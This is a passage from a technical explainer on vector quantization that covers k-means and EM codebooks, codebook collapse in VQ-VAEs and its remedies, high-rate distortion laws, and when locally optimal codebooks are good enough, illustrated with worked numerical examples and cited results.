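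This is a local guarantee, like those EM already had, and it gives no way to find a good starting point. The global theorem for gradient EM does start from random data points, but it requires more centres than components and a much larger separation. For mixtures with arbitrary weights and covariances, Shah and colleagues cite moment-based algorithms that don't need a good starting point. The running time of these algorithms is at least d raised to a power that grows with the number of components, and there is strong evidence that no efficient method can avoid this growth.

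## How do neural networks learn codebooks by gradient descent?

In every problem so far, the data stayed fixed and only the centres moved. When a neural network contains a codebook, the points that the codebook quantizes are outputs of an earlier part of the same network, so training moves the data as well as the centres. This can let gradient descent escape some bad codebooks, but it also creates a new way for codes to fall out of use.

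### One pass through a vector-quantized autoencoder

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the standard design, the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). It compresses an image or a recording in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns the input x into one or more vectors. Call one of them z.
2. The quantizer replaces z with the nearest code, $\mu_j$.
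3. A decoder network turns the codes into a reconstruction $\hat x$ of the input.

In one of their experiments, the encoder turns a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors, and the model replaces each vector with one of 512 codes. Identifying a code takes 9 bits, so the compressed image needs about 43 times fewer bits than the original.

Training has to reduce the difference between x and $\hat x$, but the second step blocks the gradient. A small change in z usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the derivative of the reconstruction with respect to z is zero almost everywhere. The *straight-through estimator* skips the quantizer in the backward pass. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the decoder's input, $\mu_j$, and applies it to z as if z and $\mu_j$ were equal. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) points out that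 this gives the encoder a biased gradient but works anyway.

The copied gradient bypasses the codes, so they need a loss of their own. For a single vector z, the full loss is

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\|\mathrm{sg}[z]-\mu_j\|^2+\beta\,\|z-\mathrm{sg}[\mu_j]\|^2,$$

where sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term trains the decoder and, through the straight-through estimator, the encoder. The second, the *codebook loss*, moves the chosen code toward z. The third, the *commitment loss*, moves z toward the chosen code. Without it, the encoder's outputs could keep growing if the codes learned more slowly than the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 gave much the same results.

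Many later systems replace the codebook loss with a moving average, which the same paper describes in an appendix. Each code keeps a running count $N_j$ and a running sum of the vectors it has received, both of which decay by a factor γ per batch, and its position is the sum divided by the count. If code j receives $n_j$ vectors with mean $\bar z_j$ in the current batch, this works out as

$$\mu_j\leftarrow\mu_j+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,n_j}{N_j^{\text{new}}}\,(\bar z_j-\mu_j).$$

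With γ = 0.99, a code that receives a steady number of vectors per batch moves 1 per cent of the way to its batch mean at each update, whatever that number is. Gradient descent on the codebook loss instead moves frequently used codes faster than rarely used ones. EM and gradient EM differ in the same way.

### A frozen encoder gives online k-means

If the encoder stops changing, its outputs form a fixed data set. For an encoder output z, a gradient step on the codebook loss moves only the nearest code, and moves it toward z. This is the online k-means update described earlier. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the codes converge to the set of points with zero gradient if the data are bounded and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

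At such a point, every code that receives data is at the mean of its data. This is a weak guarantee, since the bad solution for the three clusters at −2, 0 and 2 also satisfies it. A codebook with dead codes can satisfy it too, because the condition doesn't apply to codes that receive no data. The moving average doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumptions, because its step size stays near 1 per cent, so the codes keep fluctuating around the fixed point.

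Suppose the inputs are 1 and 3, the encoder passes them on unchanged, and the codes are at 1.5 and 8. The boundary between the codes is at 4.75, so both inputs, whose mean is 2, go to the code at 1.5. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the average codebook loss would move this code to 1.6, and one moving-average step with a steady count would move it to 1.505 instead. The code at 8 stays where it is under both methods. Its gradient is zero, and under the moving average its count and sum both shrink by 1 per cent, so their ratio is still 8.

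Further steps bring the first code to 2, where it stops. The distortion is now 1, although codes at 1 and 3 would reduce it to zero.

### What changes when the encoder learns

Now suppose the encoder learns too, starting from codes at 2 and 8. Assume it can move each output independently and the decoder returns the code it receives. The decoder then reconstructs both inputs as 2.

For the input 3, the reconstruction gradient is 2(2 − 3) = −2, and the straight-through estimator applies it to the encoder's output, which is also 3. The commitment gradient with β = 0.25 is 2 × 0.25 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. They sum to −1.5, so a step of size 0.1 moves the output up to 3.15. By symmetry, the output for the input 1 moves down to 0.85. The mean of the outputs is still 2, so the code doesn't move, and the decoder doesn't change either.

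The encoder's outputs keep spreading. After 22 steps, the upper one passes 5, the boundary between the codes, and the code at 8 receives its first data point. If the encoder had been frozen, that code would never have been used.

Once both codes are in use, their positions hardly matter. The encoder can map 1 to 2 and 3 to 8, and the decoder can learn to map 2 back to 1 and 8 back to 3. A codebook that fits the original data poorly then gives a perfect reconstruction. So a bad local minimum of the k-means loss is not necessarily one for the whole network.

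This rescue depends on the commitment weight. With the code μ fixed, the two gradients on an output cancel at

$$z=\mu+\frac{x-\mu}\beta.$$

If the second code is too far away to reach, the outputs settle as follows:

| β | Outputs settle at | Average squared distance to the code | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2 and 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

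*Transporting Quantiles to Codebook* (2026) similarly describes β as controlling how fast the reconstruction loss makes the encoder's outputs expand. When β is 2, the outputs contract toward the used code and away from the unused one. The quantization error falls to a quarter of its starting value, but the reconstruction does not improve. A low quantization error can therefore result merely from the encoder shrinking its outputs. In *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) insist on comparing quantizers on identical features, because multiplying all the features by a number *a* multiplies the lowest achievable distortion by *a*².

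### Codebook collapse

Large codebooks often leave most of their codes unused, which practitioners call *codebook collapse*. They measure it by *utilization*, the share of codes that receive at least one vector from the evaluation data, and by *perplexity*, the exponential of the entropy of code use. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) interprets perplexity as the effective number of active codes.

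Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, trained standard VQ-VAEs on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. Utilization was 3.8 per cent and perplexity 527 with 16,384 codes, compared with 0.6 per cent and 481 with 100,000 codes. The larger codebook was no more useful, since both models used about 600 codes.

Researchers have offered four explanations for this.

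**Poor initialization.** If codes start far from the encoder's outputs, all the outputs map to a few of them, and the rest, like the code at 8, never receive a gradient.

**Mismatched distributions.** In their paper on distributional matching, Fang and colleagues argue that codes go unused when their distribution differs from that of the features. They drew features uniformly from one disk and codes from another of the same size. As they moved the disks together, utilization rose from 2 to 100 per cent and the quantization error fell from 1.19 to 0.05. They also prove that if codes are drawn at random from a distribution, full utilization and vanishing error are possible together only if that distribution covers the same region as the features. The mismatch describes a collapsed codebook more than it explains the collapse, because either poor initialization or an encoder that changes during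 training could produce it.

**Encoder drift.** Lu and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Beyond Stationarity* (February 2026). An encoder update based on one input changes the outputs for all inputs, but only the code chosen for that input moves. Another input's output may therefore drift out of its code's cell before that code is updated.

A perfect codebook can fail in this way. Suppose the codes are at 1 and 3, with half the data at each. If the encoder suddenly shifts all its outputs up by 1.5, to 2.5 and 4.5, both groups are nearest to the code at 3, and the code at 1 is dead. Slow drift is harmless because the codes can follow it. If the outputs move up by s per batch and each code moves 1 per cent of the way to its outputs, the gap between them grows to 100 × s. The lower group changes code only if this gap reaches 1, half the distance between the codes, so both codes survive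 if s is below 0.01. The codes in a larger codebook are closer together, so slower drift can kill them, which fits the observation that large codebooks collapse more.

**Feedback through the straight-through error.** In June 2026, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, added a loop to the drift account. The straight-through estimator uses the decoder's gradient at the code instead of at z. The resulting error in the encoder's gradient is approximately

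$$J^\top H\,(\mu_j-z),$$

where J is the derivative of z with respect to the encoder's weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the decoder's input. Dead codes increase the distance between z and its code, which increases this error. If the larger error also makes the encoder move more, more codes die.

The formula gives the size of the error but doesn't show that the error makes codes die. In the example with codes at 2 and 8, H is 2 and $\mu_j-z$ is −1 for the upper output, so the error is −2. This error is the entire reconstruction gradient, and it revived the unused code.

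### What would tell the accounts apart

An experiment can vary the start and the encoder's movement separately. Three of the four combinations already have an answer:

| Codes start | Encoder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At k-means centroids of the features | Frozen | The codes stay close to where they are, by the k-means argument |
| Far from the features | Frozen | Standard methods have high error and poor utilization |
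| At k-means centroids of the features | Learning | Utilization falls |

A bad start and a learning encoder can each cause collapse without the other. The second row comes from a simulation in *Distributional Matching*, where the features follow a fixed Gaussian with mean 5 in every coordinate and the codes start around 0. No encoder is moving, so drift cannot be the cause. For the third row, *NSVQ* trained an ordinary autoencoder until it converged, placed the codes by k-means and then switched on quantization. The encoder kept moving and codes fell out of use, so a bad start cannot be the whole cause.

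The *NSVQ* paper also tests drift directly by multiplying the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10. In the unprotected network, a higher rate led to more drift, more frequent changes of code, a collapse in utilization and very poor reconstructions. In a second network, which had two of the remedies described below, the encoder also drifted more at higher rates, but utilization and reconstruction quality barely changed. This is good evidence that codes die when they can't keep up with the encoder.

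The experiment is weaker evidence for the feedback loop, since it would come out the same way if drift caused all the damage. Drift alone can leave codes behind. In a simulation in *Beyond Stationarity*, a cloud of 1,500 points moves by a rule that doesn't depend on the codes, and moving-average codes fail to follow it. But the cloud moves very fast, starting with a step of about 1.4 standard deviations. A more realistic test would train an ordinary autoencoder and let a codebook follow its outputs without influencing them. If as many codes died as in a VQ-VAE whose encoder started in the same state, the feedback loop wouldn't be needed to explain the dead codes.

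In *Beyond Stationarity*, larger batches gave better reconstructions, which Lu and colleagues attribute to updating more codes at each step. They also say that a batch containing the whole data set would eliminate dead codes, but that can't be right in general, because a code with an empty cell receives no gradient from any batch. In the example above, both inputs were in every batch and the code at 8 still had no gradient.

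### Placing and replacing codes

The simplest remedies also work for ordinary k-means. They are initializing the codes from data, with k-means or k-means++, and moving dead codes. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* resets a code to an average of recent encoder outputs when it has received too few vectors over a recent window of batches. Among thresholds from 1 to 5, a threshold of 2 worked best, and the resets improved reconstruction in both architectures the paper compares. *NSVQ* instead replaces a dead code with a copy of one in use and can add a little noise to separate the two, much like the relocation of Gaussians in 3D splatting.

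Replacement treats the symptom whatever the cause, so its success is weak evidence for any particular account. It also can't put codes where the encoder maps no data.

### Updates that reach unchosen codes

A second group of methods moves codes that no vector selected. The kernel rule in *Beyond Stationarity* moves every unchosen code toward z by an amount proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-\mu_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)(z-\mu_j).$$

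The weight is an unnormalized form of the responsibility in a Gaussian mixture. Training starts with 2σ² = 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 after each epoch, so the rule resembles deterministic annealing. The decoder still receives only the nearest code. This matters because van den Oord and colleagues tried to train from scratch with soft assignments that gradually harden, and failed. Their decoder learned to recover the continuous values from the soft mixture, so no real quantization took place.

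Like any responsibility, the weight is close to zero when the code is far from the output. For an output at 3 and a code at 8, it is $e^{-25}$, or about $10^{-11}$. The *NSVQ* method therefore combines replacement with a normalized version of the kernel rule. In a test with 65,536 codes on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the share of codes used was 1.4 per cent with neither, 99.1 per cent with the kernel rule alone and 100 per cent with both.

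SimVQ updates the unchosen codes by making all codes share parameters. It fixes a random codebook C and trains only a matrix W that multiplies it, so a gradient on one code changes W and moves the others too. In one dimension, W is a single number. If the fixed codes are 1.5 and 8, moving the first to 2 requires W = 4/3, which moves the second to about 10.7, further from the data. Because W scales both codes by the same factor, no value of W puts them at 1 and 3.

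Lu and colleagues raise this objection in *Beyond Stationarity*, arguing that codes under such a constraint generally can't reach a k-means solution. Their alternative, TransVQ, passes the fixed codes through a small transformer block, which can transform the codebook nonlinearly as well as linearly. They say it preserves convergence to k-means, but their proof assumes that the codes move freely, so it applies to TransVQ only if the block can place every code independently.

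Their experiments on CelebA-HQ, 30,000 photographs of celebrities, show when the constraint matters. The measure is rFID, which compares the statistics of original and reconstructed images in the features of an image-recognition network; lower is better. All the codebooks in this table have 8,912 codes and full utilization:

| Method | rFID, 3-dimensional codes | rFID, 64-dimensional codes |
|---|---|---|
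| Moving average | 17.93 | 19.39 |
| SimVQ | 21.69 | 14.37 |
| Kernel rule | 16.89 | 14.01 |
| TransVQ | 17.35 | 13.70 |

SimVQ does worst in three dimensions, where W has only 9 entries, and comes close to the other two in 64 dimensions, where W has 4,096.

### Matching the two distributions

Distribution matching adds a loss that pulls the whole codebook toward the features. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that treats the code vectors and the features as Gaussian and minimizes the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. In one dimension, the squared distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

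The outputs 1 and 3 have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while the codes at 2 and 8 have mean 5 and standard deviation 3. The squared distance between these two pairs of statistics is (5 − 2)² + (3 − 1)² = 13, and it reaches zero only when the codes are at 1 and 3, the best codebook. The gradient of this loss moves the unused code at 8 immediately, because a code's position affects the mean and standard deviation even if no output is assigned to it.

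Two codes are an unusually favourable case. With more codes, many arrangements have the same mean and covariance, and the ordinary codebook loss determines which of them is learned. In the 2026 paper's simulations of features in two separate clusters, the Gaussian version got worse as the clusters moved apart. A version that compares the full distributions did better, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of features and codes.

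On FFHQ, the Gaussian version used all the codes at every codebook size, and its reconstruction loss fell from 0.0093 with 16,384 codes to 0.0083 with 100,000. The standard VQ-VAE's loss stayed at about 0.012. On ImageNet, the Gaussian version's loss fell from 0.0242 to 0.0223 over the same range of codebook sizes, compared with about 0.029 for the standard VQ-VAE.

### Changing the gradient or removing the search

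The *rotation trick* changes only the encoder's gradient. It treats the step from z to its code as a rotation and a rescaling, and holds both constant during backpropagation. The gradient that reaches z then makes the same angle with z as the original gradient made with the code. In the example on a line, there is nothing to rotate, but the output is 3 and the code is 2, so the scale factor is 2/3 and the gradient of −2 becomes −4/3. An unchosen code still receives no gradient. If the trick reduced collapse with everything else unchanged, that would support the feedback account.

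Fixed grids avoid the problem because they have no centres to learn. *Finite scalar quantization* (FSQ) rounds each coordinate of z to one of a few levels. For example, three coordinates with 8 levels and three with 5 give 64,000 combinations. The related methods LFQ and BSQ allow two values per coordinate. A bad start cannot misplace the grid points, since they are fixed, so the encoder has to do all the adjusting.

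But a grid can't follow the shape of the data. Suppose z has two coordinates that are always equal, and there are 16 codes. A grid with four levels per coordinate has only 4 of its 16 points on the diagonal, so the other 12 go unused. If the codes could move freely, all 16 could lie on the diagonal, and for evenly spread data their squared error would be 16 times lower. In their rate-distortion paper, Fang and colleagues prove a general form of this advantage for data in a low-dimensional subspace. An encoder trained together with the grid can avoid much of this extra error by spreading its outputs over both coordinates.

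### Does using every code mean a low error?

A codebook that minimizes distortion uses every code, unless fewer codes already give zero error, because an unused code could lower the error by splitting a cell that still has variance. The same paper proves this and also proves that a codebook can use every code without minimizing distortion. For example, the bad solution for the clusters at −2, 0 and 2 uses all three centres.

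To see how much this matters in practice, Fang and colleagues took a trained image tokenizer (a network that turns images into codes), froze its encoder and replaced only the quantizer. Every method then had to quantize the same ImageNet features with 65,536 possible codes. The last column gives the rFID after the decoder had adapted to each quantizer:

| Quantizer | Codes used | Quantization error | rFID |
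|---|---|---|---|
| Standard codebook | 0.2% | 0.422 | 5.05 |
| Moving average | 65.5% | 0.217 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian matching | 99.6% | 0.201 | 0.92 |
| Full distribution matching | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.86 |
| FSQ | 100% | 0.272 | 1.23 |
| BSQ | 100% | 0.231 | 1.07 |

The moving-average codebook leaves a third of its codes unused, yet has a lower error than either fixed grid. Across all 13 quantizers, the rank correlation with rFID was 0.996 for quantization error and −0.54 for utilization. Very low utilization is a reliable sign of poor reconstruction, but above about two thirds, utilization indicates little about reconstruction quality.

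This comparison puts the fixed grids at a disadvantage, because the encoder cannot adapt to them. But learned codebooks can also have higher utilization without lower error. *Distributional Matching* reports another frozen-feature test, in which a moving-average codebook of 4,096 codes had 99.9 per cent utilization and an error of 0.321. A standard codebook had only 38.2 per cent utilization, but its error was lower, at 0.305, and its rFID was better, at 1.25 against 1.69.

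When the encoder learns too, the grids do better than a collapsed codebook but still trail the best learned ones. *NSVQ* reports these results for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 65,536 codes (64,000 for FSQ):

| Method | Codes used | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| Standard codebook (VQGAN) | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| Moving average | 4.5% | 3.23 |
| LFQ | 100% | 2.88 |
| FSQ | 100% | 2.80 |
| SimVQ | 100% | 2.39 |
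| NSVQ | 100% | 2.10 |

For the last row, training also freezes the encoder once the commitment loss stops falling, lets the codes and decoder settle, and then refines the decoder. The rFID was already 2.24 before these steps, so the kernel rule and replacement account for most of the improvement over the standard codebook.

### Full codebooks in a few dimensions

Networks with equal codebook utilization can also differ in their features. In *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026) found an audio network that used all 4,096 of its codes, but whose 512-dimensional features varied almost entirely in 4 directions. They define the effective dimension as the number of directions needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance. Adding codes doesn't help much when the features have lost the information that the codes should represent.

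Their explanation uses a simplified model with a linear encoder and decoder, in which the best possible channel with $\log_2k$ bits replaces the nearest-code step. Such a channel spends its bits on the directions with the most variance and ignores every direction whose variance is below a threshold D. The threshold satisfies

$$\sum_{j:\,\lambda_j>D}\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_j}D=\log_2 k,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the features in direction j.

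An autoencoder learns directions with large variance first, so starting quantization too early can stop it from learning the smaller ones. Suppose there are 16 codes, and quantization starts when one direction has reached a variance of 16 and a second has reached only 0.05 on its way to 0.5. The threshold for keeping a direction is then 0.0625, so the channel drops the second. With β = 1, the reconstruction and commitment gradients cancel in that direction (the middle row of the earlier table on β), so its variance stops growing. If quantization had started after the second variance reached 0.5, the threshold would have been 0.18 and the channel would have kept both directions.

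The remedy is to train an ordinary autoencoder first and add the codebook later. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 20,000 ImageNet photographs with 16,384 codes and the same total number of training steps for each method:

| Training | Codes used | Effective dimension of the codebook | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.0% | 2 | 81.0 |
| K-means start and replacement of dead codes | 99.9% | 3 | 69.7 |
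| The same, after 40,000 steps without quantization | 99.8% | 17 | 50.6 |

Replacing codes fixed the utilization but put the codes back into the same few directions. Starting quantization late then lowered the rFID by more than replacement had, without changing utilization. A higher effective dimension does not always mean a lower loss. On the full ImageNet data, the effective dimension was highest, at 18, after 30,000 steps without quantization, but the validation loss was lowest after 10,000.

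In the model, removing the commitment loss also lets the lost directions recover. In the real image network, removing it while resetting dead codes restored the dimension, but the final loss was worse. Zhao and colleagues suspect that real codes adapt too slowly to follow the encoder once it is free of the commitment loss, whereas the model's channel adapts instantly.

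## When is a locally optimal codebook good enough?

A local optimum is usually good enough for compression when the data are spread smoothly, because many different codebooks then have nearly the same distortion. It can be useless when the data form distinct clusters and the codebook has only about one code per cluster.

### How distortion falls with the number of codes

Suppose the data are spread evenly over a d-dimensional region and k codes divide it into cells of equal volume. A cell's volume is proportional to 1/k, so its width is proportional to $k^{-1/d}$ and the average squared distance to its code is proportional to $k^{-2/d}$. Zador extended this rule to uneven data in a thesis in the 1960s, and Gersho studied the best cell shapes in 1979. If the data have density ρ, the lowest distortion with k codes is approximately

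$$D^*_k\approx G_d\left(\int\rho(x)^{d/(d+2)}\,dx\right)^{(d+2)/d}k^{-2/d},$$

where $G_d$ depends only on the dimension. As Aydin (2025) explains in *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces*, the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as k grows, provided that the average of $\|x\|^{2+\delta}$ is finite for some δ > 0. Aydin also proves that for data on a smooth m-dimensional surface, under mild conditions, m replaces d. Features with 512 coordinates that vary along only 4 directions therefore behave like 4-dimensional data.

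The law gives the true rate only if the data distribution has a density. Boutoille and Pagès (2026), in *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences*, note that without one the limit of $k^{2/d}D^*_k$ is zero. A finite data set, for example, has no density, and its distortion reaches zero once every point has its own code. For real data, the law is therefore useful only while each code represents many points.

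The exact cell shape matters little. The best cells in the plane are hexagons, with $G_2\approx0.160$, and a grid of squares has 0.167, about 4 per cent more. The best shape in three dimensions is still a conjecture. *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (2007) points out that plain grids achieve the optimal rate in every dimension. For evenly spread data in 8 dimensions, a grid is at most 18 per cent worse than the best codebook, because a ball has the lowest average squared distance to its centre of any shape with the same volume.

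### What wasted codes cost

If a fraction w of the codes is wasted and the rest are placed optimally, the distortion rises by a factor of $(1-w)^{-2/d}$:

| Dimension | 10% of codes wasted | Half the codes wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +23% | +300% |
| 2 | +11% | +100% |
| 8 | +2.7% | +19% |
| 64 | +0.3% | +2.2% |

The law assumes small cells, but the cells in the last row are large. With 65,536 codes, a grid on a 64-dimensional cube can cut only 16 of the 64 directions in half. Still, this grid's distortion is only 19 per cent lower than that of a single code, so losing a tenth of the codes can't raise the distortion much.

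Uneven placement raises the distortion even less. If one half of an evenly spread data set in 8 dimensions has 50 per cent more codes than the other, the distortion is only 0.6 per cent above the optimum, as long as the codes are well placed within each half. There are many ways to divide the codes this unevenly, so many quite different codebooks have almost the same loss.

The best codebook spreads its codes with density proportional to $\rho^{d/(d+2)}$, slightly more evenly than the data. For a round Gaussian, using the data's own density instead raises the distortion by 3.6 per cent in 8 dimensions and 0.05 per cent in 64. Fang and colleagues use this closeness to justify matching the distribution of codes to that of the features. (Their paper prints the exponent upside down, but it tends to 1 either way.)

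These calculations show how much particular mistakes worsen the fit, but they don't rule out worse local minima. The evidence that such minima are uncommon in large codebooks comes from experiments. In *e-means*, Bessa, Mazaré and colleagues (2026) fitted 16,384 or 65,536 codes to one or ten million vectors from four collections. Lloyd's algorithm, started from random data points and run for 25 iterations, had a test distortion 0.4 to 1.4 per cent above that of their method, which uses moving averages. With k-means++ starts, the difference was 0.3 to 0.85 per cent. In a separate test with 16,384 codes, their method's test distortion rose by 2.6 per cent when they stopped it from reviving dead codes.

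Nobody knows the global minimum for data sets of this size, so all the methods could be missing the same improvement. Bessa and colleagues computed the exact optimum for data sets of up to about 40 points and found that the chance of reaching it falls steeply as the numbers of points and clusters grow. Large codebooks therefore almost never reach the exact optimum, though they often reach very similar losses.

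### When one misplaced code is expensive

Ten equally large, round clusters in 8 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and one code each, have a distortion of 8. If one code instead covers two clusters whose means are a distance Δ apart, and the spare code goes to a third cluster, the distortion rises by about Δ²/20, by the merging formula given earlier. That is an increase of about 63 per cent when Δ is 10, and it makes the distortion more than 60 times as large when Δ is 100. The distortion grows without limit as Δ increases.

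One code in ten is misplaced here. With smooth data in the same dimension, wasting a tenth of the codes raises the error by only 2.7 per cent. The increase is larger here because the gap between clusters is large relative to their width. If Δ is only 2, the clusters overlap heavily and the same mistake raises the error by 2 or 3 per cent.

The number of codes per cluster also matters. With 100 codes per cluster, a random start almost never leaves a cluster without a code. The remaining error comes from uneven sharing, because the number of codes that start in a cluster typically differs from 100 by about ten. By the high-rate law, this raises the distortion by roughly 0.16 per cent in 8 dimensions. Wide gaps between clusters keep these numbers fixed during training, so different starts lead to different local minima with almost the same loss.

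A large codebook can therefore work well from a random start, even on clustered data. A small codebook with about one code per cluster and widely separated clusters needs the better starts or swaps described earlier.

### Equal loss, different centres

Two codebooks can have the same distortion and still divide the data differently. For a round Gaussian in the plane with variance 1, the two best centres lie on any line through the mean, about 0.80 from it on either side. A horizontal pair and a vertical pair both have a distortion of 1.36.

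The *minimal matching distance* between two partitions is the smallest fraction of points on which they disagree, over all ways of relabelling the clusters. For the horizontal and vertical pairs it is one half, the largest possible value for two clusters. Large codebooks can differ just as much. If the data are spread evenly around a circle and the codes are equally spaced, turning the whole codebook by half a cell leaves the distortion unchanged, but the new partition disagrees with the old one on half the points, however the clusters are relabelled.

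Most real data lack such perfect symmetry. If the population distortion has a single best solution, an algorithm that always finds the global optimum returns nearly the same centres from every large sample (von Luxburg, *Clustering stability*, 2010). Real k-means doesn't have this property, because its result also depends on where the centres start. When three centres are fitted to two well-separated Gaussians on a line, with at least one starting in each, the extra centre ends up splitting one Gaussian in about half the runs and the other in the rest (*How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, 2009). If the Gaussians are equally large and wide, the two outcomes have the same loss but a minimal matching distance of one half, so two independent runs disagree on about a quarter of the data on average.

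Another common measure is the *adjusted Rand index*, which counts the pairs of points that are grouped together in both partitions or separated in both, and corrects for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected between random partitions (Dicks and Wales, 2023, *Evolution of K-means solution landscapes with the addition of dataset outliers*). Wu, Dicks and Wales (2023), in *Archetypal solution spaces for clustering gene expression datasets*, used it to compare k-means solutions with clinical labels. On 40 cancer samples with three known subtypes, the index had a median of 0.26 and a maximum of 0.67 across the local minima. It varied widely even among low-loss minima, so these must divide the samples differently. The most accurate partition was above the lowest loss, about 15 per cent of the way up the range.

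Related evidence comes from sparse dictionaries, which represent a network's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned directions. They differ from k-means codebooks, but people interpret their directions as concepts in much the same way. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trained three dictionaries from different random seeds on one language model and compared the groups of related words that each produced. A third dictionary recovered 72 to 75 per cent of the words that the other two agreed on, while the full groups varied more. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) groups dictionary directions by k-means and compares the groups across training runs. Because k-means can group the same directions differently each time, the paper measures agreement relative to the agreement between repeated k-means runs on a single dictionary. The difference between the methods it tests grows as the groups become finer.

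### Categories, compression and tokens

For compression, it doesn't matter which of several equally good codebooks a run finds, as long as the sender and receiver use the same one.

A locally optimal codebook can also be good enough when its codes are used as tokens. In many speech systems, k-means centroids form the codebook and the index of the nearest centroid is the token (*Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*, 2025). *ClusterVAD* (2026) uses such codes to detect when someone is speaking. Across nine codebooks, fitted with three seeds on each of three subsets of the data, the error in detecting pauses averaged 8.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The codebook still needs enough clusters, since the error was 46.5 per cent with only two.

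Even if two codebooks work equally well, their tokens aren't interchangeable. Token 17 may stand for one sound in one codebook and a different sound in the other. A model trained on one codebook's tokens needs that codebook afterwards, so the engineer has to save it.

Treating centres as real categories, such as cancer subtypes or kinds of speech sound, requires much more evidence. Researchers should at least check that training finds the same centres from different starting points and different samples. If it doesn't, the categories from one run may depend as much on the random seed as on the data. Boundaries that pass through dense regions are another warning sign, because small shifts in the centres then move many points into a different category.

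Even perfect agreement between runs doesn't prove that the categories are real. In one dimension, two centres always split a single Gaussian at its mean, so every run gives the same answer although the data contain only one group. Von Luxburg gives an example with three clusters, two of them close together. With two centres, the best solution reliably merges the close pair, so the result is stable although the number of clusters is wrong.

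### Data with no true centres

Most of the recovery theorems assume that the data come from the kind of mixture being fitted. *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM* (2018) points out that earlier guarantees for EM also assumed the correct number of fitted centres. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly.

If we fit two equally weighted Gaussians of standard deviation 1 to a single bell curve with standard deviation 2, the best centres are at about −1.53 and 1.53. They reflect the spread of the data, but neither marks a separate group. The curve is a mixture of unit-variance Gaussians only if the means follow a continuous bell curve, so no finite number of centres is correct.

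When there are no true centres to recover, the target is the best approximation of the chosen size. For the likelihood loss, this is the mixture with the smallest relative entropy from the data distribution. *Unsupervised spectral-band feature identification for optimal process discrimination* (2022) cites a result by Dwivedi and colleagues that EM converges to this mixture in a setting where the fitted model has too few components. The mixture's centres are then near the true ones, but not at them.

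For k-means, the target is the set of centres with the lowest population distortion. Pollard proved in 1981 that the best centres for a sample converge to the best centres for the population if the data have finite variance. *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (Blanchard, Jaffe and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) shows how this can fail without finite variance. In its example, the probability that |X| exceeds t is 1/t² for t ≥ 1, and the best two population centres are at −2 and 2. As the sample grows, its best centres keep jumping to roughly 0 and √N, or −√N and 0, up to logarithmic factors, because one centre is placed at a single extreme point. Requiring every cluster to hold a suitable share of the data restores convergence, though the right share is usually unknown. Blanchard and colleagues treat an extremely small cluster as a warning that all the centres may be meaningless.

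Many of the other results don't assume that the data come from a mixture. EM never increases the likelihood loss on any data set. The k-means++ bound, the guarantee for swapping centres, and the optimality test for mixtures of unlimited size also hold for any data set. These results concern the loss, so they apply even when there is no true mixture to recover.

The theorems about partial recovery, by contrast, are stated in terms of true means, which don't exist here. Some of their conclusions still hold if the data form compact clusters with wide empty gaps between them, whatever the clusters' shape. A centre that alone covers several whole clusters is still at their overall mean, and arrangements like the bad solution for the clusters at −2, 0 and 2 can still be local minima. If there are no gaps, two centres may share a dense region, and neither has to be near its middle.
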